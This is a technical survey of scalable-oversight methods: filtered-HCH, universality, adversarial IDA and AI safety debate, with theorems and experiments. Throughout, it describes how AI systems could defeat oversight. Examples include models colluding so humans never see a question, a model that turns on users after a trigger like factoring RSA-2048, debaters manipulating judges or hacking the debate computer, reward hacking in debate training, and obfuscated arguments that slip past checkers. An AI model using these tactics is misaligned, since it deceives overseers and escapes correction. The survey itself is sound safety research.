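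The method uses two procedures that call each other. The first, filtered-HCH, answers a question by splitting it up and consulting further copies, as HCH does. Before it releases the answer, it sends a transcript of the work to the second procedure, Filter. Filter looks for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript, then judges whether that argument is good enough to treat the transcript as a problem. It does this three times and takes the majority verdict. If the verdict is against the transcript, the parent receives ⊥ instead of the answer.

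Filter calls filtered-HCH to do its own thinking, so the inspectors' work is also inspected. An ordinary answerer treats the work below her as an extension of her own thinking, but Filter treats it as a possible attempt to deceive.

Suppose that a computation with budget n becomes malicious with a small probability ε, whatever its input. A checker with the larger budget kn then becomes malicious with a probability of about kε. A bad computation gets through only if at least two of the three checks fail, and Shah puts the chance of that at

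k²ε²,

leaving out a factor of three for the different pairs of checks that could fail. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a checker that costs ten times as much as the work it checks, this is one in a million. With a checker that costs a hundred times as much, it is 1 in 10,000, no better than having no checker at all. Thorough inspection can thus defeat itself, because a larger checker has more places to go wrong.

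Shah notes that voting works much better here than on ordinary answers, because "is there a problem?" has only two possible replies, so at least two of three honest checkers must agree.

All of this assumes that failures are independent. Shah says the harder case is a specific input that is very likely to cause failure, and that he particularly didn't understand this part of the proposal. He believes the hope is that a malicious process built out of well-meaning people can occupy only a small part of the computation. A checker too small for the malicious process to run inside might then be able to detect it. He wanted a concrete example of how such a process could arise when each person sees only inputs that are safe for her. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the small checker would be capable enough to find the problem.

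### Knowing what the other computation knows

Filter can find the best argument against a transcript only if it understands what happened in it. This requires a property that Christiano calls universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a computation if it knows everything the computation knows.

Shah illustrates the need for a universal overseer with a system that produces a novel by copying from a book. An overseer may be smarter than the system and still miss the plagiarism, because it can't search every book. A universal overseer would have all the information the system has, including which book it copied. Similarly, if part of a tree is trying to trick its parent, it has some understanding of why the trick should work. A universal Filter would share that understanding and could block the answer.

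Making this precise requires defining what a computation knows. Asking the computation is not enough, since it may be hiding something. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano requires the overseer to do at least as well as any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation. One could infer from a chess program's moves, for example, that it believes Black is winning. The method of ascribing beliefs must not itself work out the answers it attributes to the computation. A machine that answers "yes" to every question will correctly answer that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say it knows this.

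He then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. Let E be an observer's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the computation's. From the observer's point of view, E₁ dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the observer learns about what the two believe, her best estimate of X is still whatever she expects the overseer's estimate to be. If Ruth hears that the overseer gives a bridge a 5% chance of collapse and the computation gives it 40%, she should believe 5%.

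This would also make training safer. Suppose the overseer rewards each action by how good it expects the result to be, and the system always picks the action with the highest reward. The overseer then believes the chosen action is better than the alternatives. If the observer trusts the overseer's judgment over the system's and her own, she has to believe this too.

Universality is a very demanding property, and it is defined relative to an observer. If Christiano is the observer, a debate that Alice judges can't be universal unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. This is a problem for any tree that limits what people may read. Christiano doesn't think a tree would be universal if its answerers read arbitrary complex inputs, because some of those inputs would probably make them behave badly. But limiting the inputs removes knowledge that people can use only on large inputs,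 so the tree can't be universal for an observer who still has that knowledge.

He suggests judging such a tree from a similarly limited viewpoint. A commenter asked why anyone should trust a viewpoint that knows less than they do. Christiano replied that if someone proved to you that an AI would look safe to a person who knew little chemistry, you should be fairly happy, even though the AI might still cause some accident that a chemist would have predicted. Chemistry is a favorable example for his argument, because the judgment of an observer who lacked the ordinary sense of what people mean would be much less reassuring. Dai feared that short messages would remove that sense.

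The guarantee is also limited, because it means only that the observer has no reason to expect a trick to succeed. A computation can still get lucky with an assumption that the overseer considers silly. Christiano points out that selecting among many computations may turn up one that does trick the overseer. The remedy is to require universality with respect to the whole process, including the selection. If a tree keeps the most persuasive of a million candidate answers, the overseer therefore has to understand the search as well as the chosen answer.

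Universality also covers only what a computation knows at present. Shah gives the example of a model that behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, the product of two very large prime numbers, and then turns against its users. Until that happens, one can't really say that the model knows it will deceive anyone, so an overseer who knows everything the model knows may find nothing wrong. An honest answerer similarly doesn't know which question would corrupt her. Christiano proposes training an adversary to look for such cases and describe them. The adversary could describe this one as "a world in which somebody has factored RSA-2048" without factoring the number itself. The designers can then train the model to behave acceptably in the cases the adversary finds.

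### When deliberate checking falls behind

The argument that deliberate safeguards should outpace accidental harm matters most for inspection, but it holds only if Filter gets more computing power as the tree grows. Christiano hopes for results in which an overseer with budget kn dominates a computation with budget n, where k is a fixed number greater than one. A checker with the same budget as the work it checks doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a human inspector with an hour to read the output of a billion answerers. The argument also fails against an outside attacker, who can study Filter before choosing a message.

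Filter can miss failures that nobody in the tree recognizes as mistakes. A plot includes knowledge of how it is supposed to work, and a universal overseer would have that knowledge too. But when Ruth's copies drift into treating lunch as a question about money, nobody in the tree knows that this is a mistake, so an overseer could know everything they know and still approve the result.

*Universality and the "Filter"* (2021) presents Filter as a method of risk analysis for the outputs of powerful AI systems, and tells a parable about this kind of failure. A tree devoted to social welfare has made excellent proposals for ten years. It now proposes to turn everybody's skin blue, because this scores higher on its welfare measures than any of its earlier proposals. A council of people finds the plan odd but approves it because of the tree's record. The treatment makes some people seriously ill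 and destroys customs that matter to others, and a third of the world's population has blue skin before anyone stops the plan. In a second version, a filter uses health records and literature that the tree never considered, and objects after four people have turned blue.

The filter in the parable succeeds because it has different information, which is more practical to aim for than complete knowledge. But the parable assumes that the filter will look in the right places, and the post doesn't settle what counts as a useful method or a problem. One reader asked how this was better than telling the human overseers to be conservative, and whether it would be very resource-intensive. The reply was that the overseers could be conservative by using a separate risk analysis, and that this might be resource-intensive.

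### Sending people to the weakest answer

Inspecting every node wastes most of the effort on sound answers. A scheme called adversarial IDA trains a second model, the adversary, to predict which answers are likely to be bad, so that people spend their time on those. Its main purpose is to reduce the human work that training needs.

A training step starts with a question, which a person either answers or splits in two. The main model answers both subquestions, and the adversary predicts how far wrong each answer is. The program accepts the answer with the lower predicted error and sends the other subquestion back to the start, where a person answers or splits it. When that answer comes back, a person combines the two answers, or asks for another pair of subquestions if she needs more. The main model then learns from the finished answers, and the adversary learns from the actual size of the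 model's errors.

For each question, people therefore follow one path down the tree. If every question is split into two subquestions for 20 levels, the full tree has 2,097,151 questions and the path has 21. The same adversary could later help an inspector trace a bad final answer to its source by predicting which subanswer at each level is the worst.

Two more stages reduce the human work further. In one, the model splits questions and combines answers by itself, and trains on the results. In the other, the model replaces the person wherever the adversary is confident enough that the model will do well.

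Shah liked the idea but thought one procedure could replace all three stages. Always sending exactly one subquestion back makes little sense when both answers are good or both are bad. He suggested deciding separately for each subquestion, with a probability that depends on the adversary's score, so that people might look at neither, one or both. When the adversary predicted that both answers were good, the model would train on its own work, as in the separate stage. The scheme's proposer agreed that merging the last stage was probably a good idea, but noted that the adversary is very bad at predicting errors at first, so training would have to begin by relying heavily on people and shift gradually to the adversary.

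The proposer did not offer the scheme as a way to build a safe AI system, and listed several ways it could make matters worse. If one of the two models became much more capable than the other, the adversary's predictions might stop being useful. If both models developed goals of their own, they could cooperate to make sure a person never saw a particular question. Even without cooperation, a model that waits for a rare signal could escape notice. The proposer suggested letting each model consult the other as a possible remedy for the first problem, but left the other two unresolved.

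Dangerous questions expose another weakness in the scheme, which treats the person's answer as correct and measures the model's errors against it. If a question corrupts the person and the model in the same way, their answers agree and the adversary gets the signal that the model did well. If the model merely finds the question hard, the adversary sends it to a person, who then has to read it. The adversary can find questions that the model answers worse than the person, but a question that corrupts the person makes the standard itself wrong.

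### The price of the safeguards

The defence of IDA recommends using these measures together. Answerers would follow a rulebook and exchange short messages while other copies inspected their work, and the tree would refuse whenever it risked entering a dangerous area. On this view, adversarial questions are a real but solvable problem. Critics thought this overstated how well the safeguards would work and gave too little attention to their difficulties.

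Even defenders of this approach expect the resulting system to be slow. Shorter messages split the same work among more answerers, and inspection at least doubles the work for each answer. If inspection with Filter multiplies the total work by ten, the tree of 19,531 questions takes as much work as 195,310 ordinary answers. Distillation recovers some of the lost speed, because the finished model answers in one step and the extra work happens mostly during training. But the finished model then runs without the inspectors, unless someone does the extra work of checking its answers too.

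According to the defence, the modified tree would be significantly less competitive than other machine-learning systems of its time, and people would not adopt it instead of them. Being less competitive could itself reduce safety, because if a cautious project has to stay ahead of less cautious ones, every safeguard that slows it down shortens its lead.

A cautious project might still build the tree for a narrower job. The tree would not have to compete with commercial systems if its users only asked it how to make the next generation of AI safe, which is the main use considered in the defence. Those users could wait for answers and spend a great deal on them. But that work may well require decision theory, which the tree must refuse to work on under the rulebook.

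## Debate as a check on questions and answers

An inspector who is a copy of the answerer shares her blind spots and gains nothing by finding a fault. Debate at least rewards finding faults, because a debater wins by exposing the other side's mistakes. Before an answerer in the tree reads a question, two AI systems could debate whether it is safe to show her. After she answers, they could debate whether the answer is true.

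### Arguing over a question before anyone reads it

The defence of IDA that recommends rulebooks credits Saunders with the first use of debate, which is to check questions. One debater says that a question is safe, the other says that it is too manipulative to look at, and a human judge picks the winner. If the judge sides with the second debater, the question never reaches the answerer, and her parent gets a refusal. A rulebook can't provide this protection, because an answerer can apply it only after she has read the question.

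The judge also needs protection from dangerous text, because otherwise the screen only changes who reads it. Irving and colleagues describe a method for material too long to show a person, which might also suit material too dangerous to show. The debaters reveal small parts and describe the rest. Suppose the question is the four-page proof containing a threat to torture copies of its reader. One debater can tell the judge that page three contains a threat and show a single line of it, keeping everything else hidden. The method works only if a debater can't fake the line it reveals, which a program can ensure by copying the line directly from the question.

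Other dangers are harder to show safely. If a question contains a string that destabilizes anyone who reads it, and nobody can explain why, an honest debater can only say that the string is dangerous and that the judge must not read it. A dishonest debater can say the same about a harmless question it wants to suppress, such as a request to check a faulty beam. The judge then has to read the question, trust one debater's claim, or refuse every question that a debater objects to.

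Screening is also slow. The tree of 19,531 questions would need one debate per question, and at ten minutes each, the debates would take one judge more than a year and a half of working time. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They expect this to take less data than training the debaters, because they assume judging is easier than debating. But the judging model is another model that an adversarial input could mislead.

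### One path down to a false answer

The second use is recursive debate. An opponent attacks one part of an answer, then one part of that part, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers, and a small case can show every step.

Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, but there are 18. To spare the judge from testing 64 numbers, the rules make Alice split her total in two. She says there are 11 primes below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The judge checks only that 11 and 8 make 19. Bob, who has also counted, says the second figure is wrong, so Alice has to split that one too.

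| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32 to 63 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48 to 63 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 48 to 55 |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 48 to 51 |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 48 to 49 |
| 48 to 49 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 49 |

The judge divides 49 by 7, and Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and tested one number. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but she could not avoid placing it, because a wrong total has at least one wrong half. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

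Debate could also catch a corrupted answerer who reports that a faulty beam is sound. Her parent sees nothing wrong with the report, but an opponent that has checked the beam can still challenge it. The opponent starts with the top-level subanswer that relies on the beam, then challenges the one below that, and after six levels the judge is looking at the drawing of that single beam.

The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the first mistake, and she says it is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until their disagreement comes down to one inference, which the judge can check by its form even if she doesn't know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues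 expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words. They also worry about a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow any three in a row but not the whole.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses the case where an AI system thinks in steps that people can't judge. Debate could save a lot of work in this case. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps and Bob picks one. Alice expands it into 1,000 simpler steps, bringing her total to 2,000, and Bob picks one of those, which is the only step the judge checks.

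### What the 2018 theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how far this can go. They replace the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. By itself, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. If one adviser can show it a statement, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. Each further reply by an opponent extends its reach. A full debate about a question q works out whether

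∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice can choose an opening statement x₀, and then a reply to each statement Bob makes, so that the judge says yes at the end whatever Bob says.

The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer after a number of statements polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and running a deterministic simulation for an exponential number of steps. If the simulation involves randomness, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, and the simple form of debate gives Bob no step to challenge.

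The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, and whoever sets up the debate can choose a judge that fits the problem. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

The assumption about the judge rules out adversarial questions, because a program that tests whether 49 is prime will do so whatever Alice says. The assumption about the debaters guarantees that Bob knows which half of Alice's answer is false, even when the range is too large for any real computer to count its primes.

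### Winning by any means

A critic of the screening proposal objected that debate recreates the problem it is meant to solve. A debater that wins by manipulating the judge gets the same reward as one that wins by telling the truth. If some questions can corrupt a careful reader, a sufficiently capable debater could presumably write one for the judge. The judge might also depart from her task for good reasons, like the answerer who replies "42" to save the world.

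Irving and colleagues want each debater to gain only when the other loses. They think one natural fix, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, makes matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together.

That conflict is also the basis of their reply to the objection. They accept that a strong enough AI might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, but they doubt that one short sentence would do it. If the rules keep statements short, Alice would need many of them to manipulate the judge, and Bob can respond after each one. He can win by pointing out the manipulation. Since both debaters are usually the same model, he should be about as good at recognising manipulation as she is at attempting it, whereas a human inspector might not be.

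Flattery and false urgency lose much of their force once Bob points them out, because they depend on the judge not noticing them. Threats can still work after he exposes them. If Alice writes "We have your daughter" and the judge believes it, the judge will still be afraid after Bob correctly explains that this is a threat. A string that affects the judge as soon as she reads it would leave Bob no time to object. Alice can also accuse Bob of manipulation before he accuses her, and the judge must then decide between them when her judgement may already be impaired.

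The reply also requires Bob to keep wanting Alice to lose. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that breaks into the computer running the debate and arranges for both sides to win forever. If Bob cares only about winning, he has no reason to expose this, though an honest Bob still could. Irving and colleagues hope that early attempts at manipulation will be clumsy enough to detect, for instance because the first speaker suddenly starts winning every time. They admit that this wouldn't help against a debater that escapes the first time it succeeds.

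Training might even weaken Bob. If both debaters become honest, neither gets much practice at exposing lies, and both may lose the skill. A debater that starts lying again would then win for a while. Irving and colleagues leave open whether training would converge or keep cycling this way.

### One false step in a hundred

Even when nobody tries to manipulate the judge, the judge depends on Bob to find the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes people debating physics problems before judges who knew little physics, including problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

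The first debates revealed fairly simple tricks. A dishonest debater could dodge precise questions, so Barnes and Christiano made both sides list explicit claims. It could also say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit.

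"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" describes a debating strategy for which the researchers found no remedy. The dishonest debater builds a long argument for a wrong answer in which almost every step is true, and neither side knows which step is false. The researchers call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they were studying.

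Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem in another way, but it can't find the bad step. The most it can say is that each step has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the error, and she has to check 90 to have a 90% chance.

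Now suppose that all 100 steps are true. A dishonest opponent can make the same accusation, that there is a mistake somewhere but it can't say where. The judge checks one step and finds it sound, which would also happen 99 times in 100 with the bad argument. If she began by thinking the two cases equally likely, her confidence in the argument rises from 50% to about 50.3%. Always siding with the accuser would defeat every long, honest argument, while always siding with the arguer would let every obfuscated one through.

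Making such an argument takes less cunning than one might expect. In the version that Barnes and Christiano give for formal logic, a debater who wants to defend a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not. It then argues for F from two claims:

A, and "if A, then F".

Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but someone unsure about A can't tell which. The debater defends each claim in a similar way with a new uncertain statement, which makes four claims, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false.

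A judge could recognise some obfuscated arguments. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that the number RSA-2048 has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which half is false without factoring the number. It could still tell the judge that factoring is known to be hard while its own proof is easy to check, so a failure to find a mistake in that proof is evidence that the proof is correct. Barnes and Christiano saw no such contrast in the physics debates. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between about 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of some small claim to favour the honest side.

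A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she expected the best reasons to be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy, and a judge without that experience can't check that feeling.

This problem severely weakens the theorem. Barnes and Christiano note that with unlimited debaters, cross-examination takes debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class. When the debaters' computing power is limited, they conclude that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which one party can write out a complete proof of manageable length and a checker can verify it with some random choices. For such problems, the debaters could write out the whole proof and let a trained model check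 every line. Likewise, in the two-level debate with 1,000 steps, Bob may have to expand every step to find the false one, which brings back the million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid. Researchers have since designed debate rules to limit obfuscated arguments. The safety case that Buhl sketched relies on debate to supply a trustworthy reward, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that it needs a further assumption about these arguments.

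Amplification is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Barnes explained that an obfuscated argument in amplification splits a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. A tree that splits a question badly and gets it wrong can look just like one that splits it well and gets it right, unless somebody unpacks the whole tree. A corrupted answerer can exploit this without lying in its own answer. It can split the question so that the answer depends on a hundred uncertain facts, pass them to honest copies and combine their best guesses. An inspector who reads the copies' work will find no lie in it, because they answered in good faith. Shah agreed that amplification has the problem, but he wasn't sure how often it would come up in practice and thought that techniques for making models robust might help.

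### Arguments that go round in a circle

Debate has a clearer advantage against circular reasoning. Suppose one copy in a tree receives the question "what is 100 + 100?" and asks a second copy for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has run out of budget, so it guesses 150, and the copies above it pass 150 back up as the answer. A larger budget only makes the circle longer. Each copy acts reasonably, but none can detect that the question has repeated.

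Shah argues that a debate shows the entire path from the first claim to the last. If Alice supports a claim with a second claim and later supports the second with the first, Bob can point to both places. Vaniver suggested a record of earlier questions, which would give a tree the same protection but would use up the room in the short messages that low-bandwidth oversight allows.

If a circular argument is longer than the debate, Bob can't show the whole circle. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a stalemate rather than a win for the debater making the circular argument, and that most important questions would need only short debates. The person he was arguing with didn't see why this was cause for optimism.

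Barnes and Christiano have a rule that deals with some of these cases. A debater gives up a small part of its score each time it pursues a claim to the next level. The judge doesn't trust a disputed claim by default, so Alice has to give up points to defend hers. If her claim rests on circular reasoning, she keeps losing points and never reaches a statement that the judge can confirm. An honest debater loses points a few times and then wins. The rule works equally well against an argument that never repeats itself and never ends. It doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because that kind of argument does reach simple statements, nearly all of them true.

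### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues worried that a person might never give up a false belief that Alice encourages, however good Bob's arguments are. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 people across five versions of an experiment. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

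Judges' accuracy in assessing a statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate about it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the judge could question the model. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate result is encouraging, but the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could have come from judges who lost confidence in a wrong belief and then guessed.

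When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

Results for model judges were mixed, and they matter more for a tree in which models do nearly all the work. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

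Carro and colleagues also formed panels of seven model judges and instructed some of them to hold a false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer in 16.5% of cases, while outvoted judges who were wrong corrected theirs in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Outvoted judges on panels of copies were therefore more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, which is a bad sign for a tree that consists of copies of one person.

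One debater in each of these debates had to argue for something false, so it was trying to mislead the judge in an ordinary sense. But nobody had trained it to win, it didn't know what the judge believed, and it had no chance to learn which arguments work on a particular judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the debaters to win. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both parts. As Alice it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticised the solution. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers did not train the judge, so any weakness it had remained. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

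When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob criticised her solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when a program rewarded her directly for correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy from adding Bob is small, but Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how long it lasted, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

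Their early runs also produced a small example of the problem that the circularity objection predicts. Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he began to win on almost every problem because the judge was inclined to believe whoever wrote more. Limiting his criticisms to 150 words or fewer stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players. They regret having to limit length, because a critic can't always explain a subtle mistake in 150 words.

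They contrast their result with another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic did learn to win with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the starting model, so that the researchers had to handicap it. They may be right, and if so, small choices in the set-up decide whether a debater learns to fool its judge. Both groups could see what had happened only because they used mathematics problems with known answers.

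The 2018 paper had the debater that searched hardest for its judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. An honest player and a liar then took turns revealing pixels, and before every move each tested thousands of continuations against the classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to commit to a particular false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't. Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, so the liar had found real weaknesses in the classifier. However, the liar could only reveal pixels that were actually in the image, and the classifier had no aims that a well-chosen pixel could change.

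## Debate rules that limit dishonest decompositions

A dishonest debater wins with an obfuscated argument when the honest debater knows that it contains a false step but can't find it. Since 2023, researchers have designed debates in which this strategy no longer works. The first design makes one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument in steps simple enough for her opponent, Bob, to check. Later designs let Bob win without finding the false step, but they also reject some sound arguments.

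### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a task that a person could check completely, given enough time. Alice carries out the task and records every step. Bob, the cross-examiner, reads the record and may stop the debate at any step he thinks is wrong. A person then judges that step alone, and her verdict settles the debate. In proofs about debate, this person is called the human oracle because others can consult her for answers but can't inspect how she reaches them.

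The task can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, and combine the rest statistically. People may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so Alice reports how likely a person is to see one, say 75% for a given study. If Bob objects, a number of people read the study. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see a clear flaw; otherwise Bob wins.

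The simplest theorem covers tasks where people always give the same answer to the same question. If the full record has T steps and each question to a person has length l, an honest debater's work grows as T log T and the judge's as l log T. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. For a record of a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so an honest debater does roughly 20 times the work of the task itself, up to a constant factor, and a person still judges only one step. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater could have to simulate exponentially many steps.

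When people's answers vary, Alice could change the final result a lot by biasing every estimate slightly. The second theorem therefore applies only to tasks where changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. For these tasks, the number of human judgements grows as K², and the honest debater wins at least three times in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

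Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, people answer the disputed question about 20 million times. Small constants are rarely a goal in proofs of this kind, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.

The method defeats obfuscated arguments because Alice must write out every step and Bob can check them all. But this requirement also keeps the theorems within the limit that Barnes and Christiano had found for debaters with limited computing power. The theorems also assume that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

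### Putting odds on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, is meant to avoid writing everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the debate continues until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

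Suppose Alice says a beam is sound. Everyone has agreed to count it as sound if it passed at least two of three tests, and it passed all three. Bob wrongly gives the claim only a 60% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and lists three subclaims, one for each test. Bob gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent. Alice picks the load test, says 80% is also too low, and the judge looks up the result.

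The payoffs depend on ρ, which sets how delicate an argument may be. With ρ = 2 and one level of splitting, they are as follows.

| Stage | Bob's probability | Comparison | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 60% that the beam is sound | Alice's answer, "sound" | ¼ × 0.6 = 0.150 |
| Split | 60% that the beam is sound | 89.6%, from Bob's odds on the tests | ½ × (0.896 − 0.6) = 0.148 |
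| Judgement | 80% that it passed the load test | The judge's answer, "passed" | 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.200 |

At the opening, a program draws a random answer using Bob's probability, and Alice earns ¼ if it matches hers. At the split, the program draws results for the three tests from Bob's probabilities. At least two tests pass 89.6% of the time, which is inconsistent with his 60%. Alice gains half the difference because she named the right direction, and would have lost that amount if she had named the wrong one. At the end, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

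Alice earns 0.498 in total and Bob loses the same amount. If he had given every true claim 100%, he would have lost only the 0.25 from the opening. If he lied more consistently by giving the tests odds that fit his 60%, he would have to give at least one test a 27% chance of failure. Alice would choose that test and collect 0.267 from the judge, and Bob would lose about 0.417 in total. The stakes double at each stage so that Bob loses more when Alice catches him than he gains by lying early.

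Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument. Her four subclaims must all be true for the argument to hold, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can tell that the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He gives each subclaim 75% and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his 0%. Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero. She also earned nothing at the opening, where an honest answer would have earned her 0.25.

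In older forms of debate, Bob lost this argument because he had to point to the false step. Here Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's odds, and she can't reliably do that if she doesn't know where the false step is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer, who often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

### Why a sound argument also has to be stable

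Bob can use the same odds dishonestly against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on ten subclaims, all true, and Alice knows it. Bob gives the main claim 0%, gives each subclaim 90%, and says that exactly one is false. Alice picks any subclaim and the judge confirms it, but she earns only 0.1. With ρ = 2, that is less than the 0.25 she should get for the truth, because Bob has spread his lie about the main claim over ten small errors.

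The method therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. Take the true answers to all the subclaims and change some of them at random in any way, as long as each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the main claim is then wrong with probability at most

ρ × ε.

A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because one error in a randomly chosen subclaim always changes the result, though each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong. Arguments with spare evidence have a lower ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, must be wrong. Each favourable study therefore has to be wrong with probability ¼ on average, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

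The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument earns on average at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The second part concerns a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff, over all the questions she might receive, to at most

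(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. An Alice who answers half of the questions correctly thus earns about half as much as one who always tells the truth.

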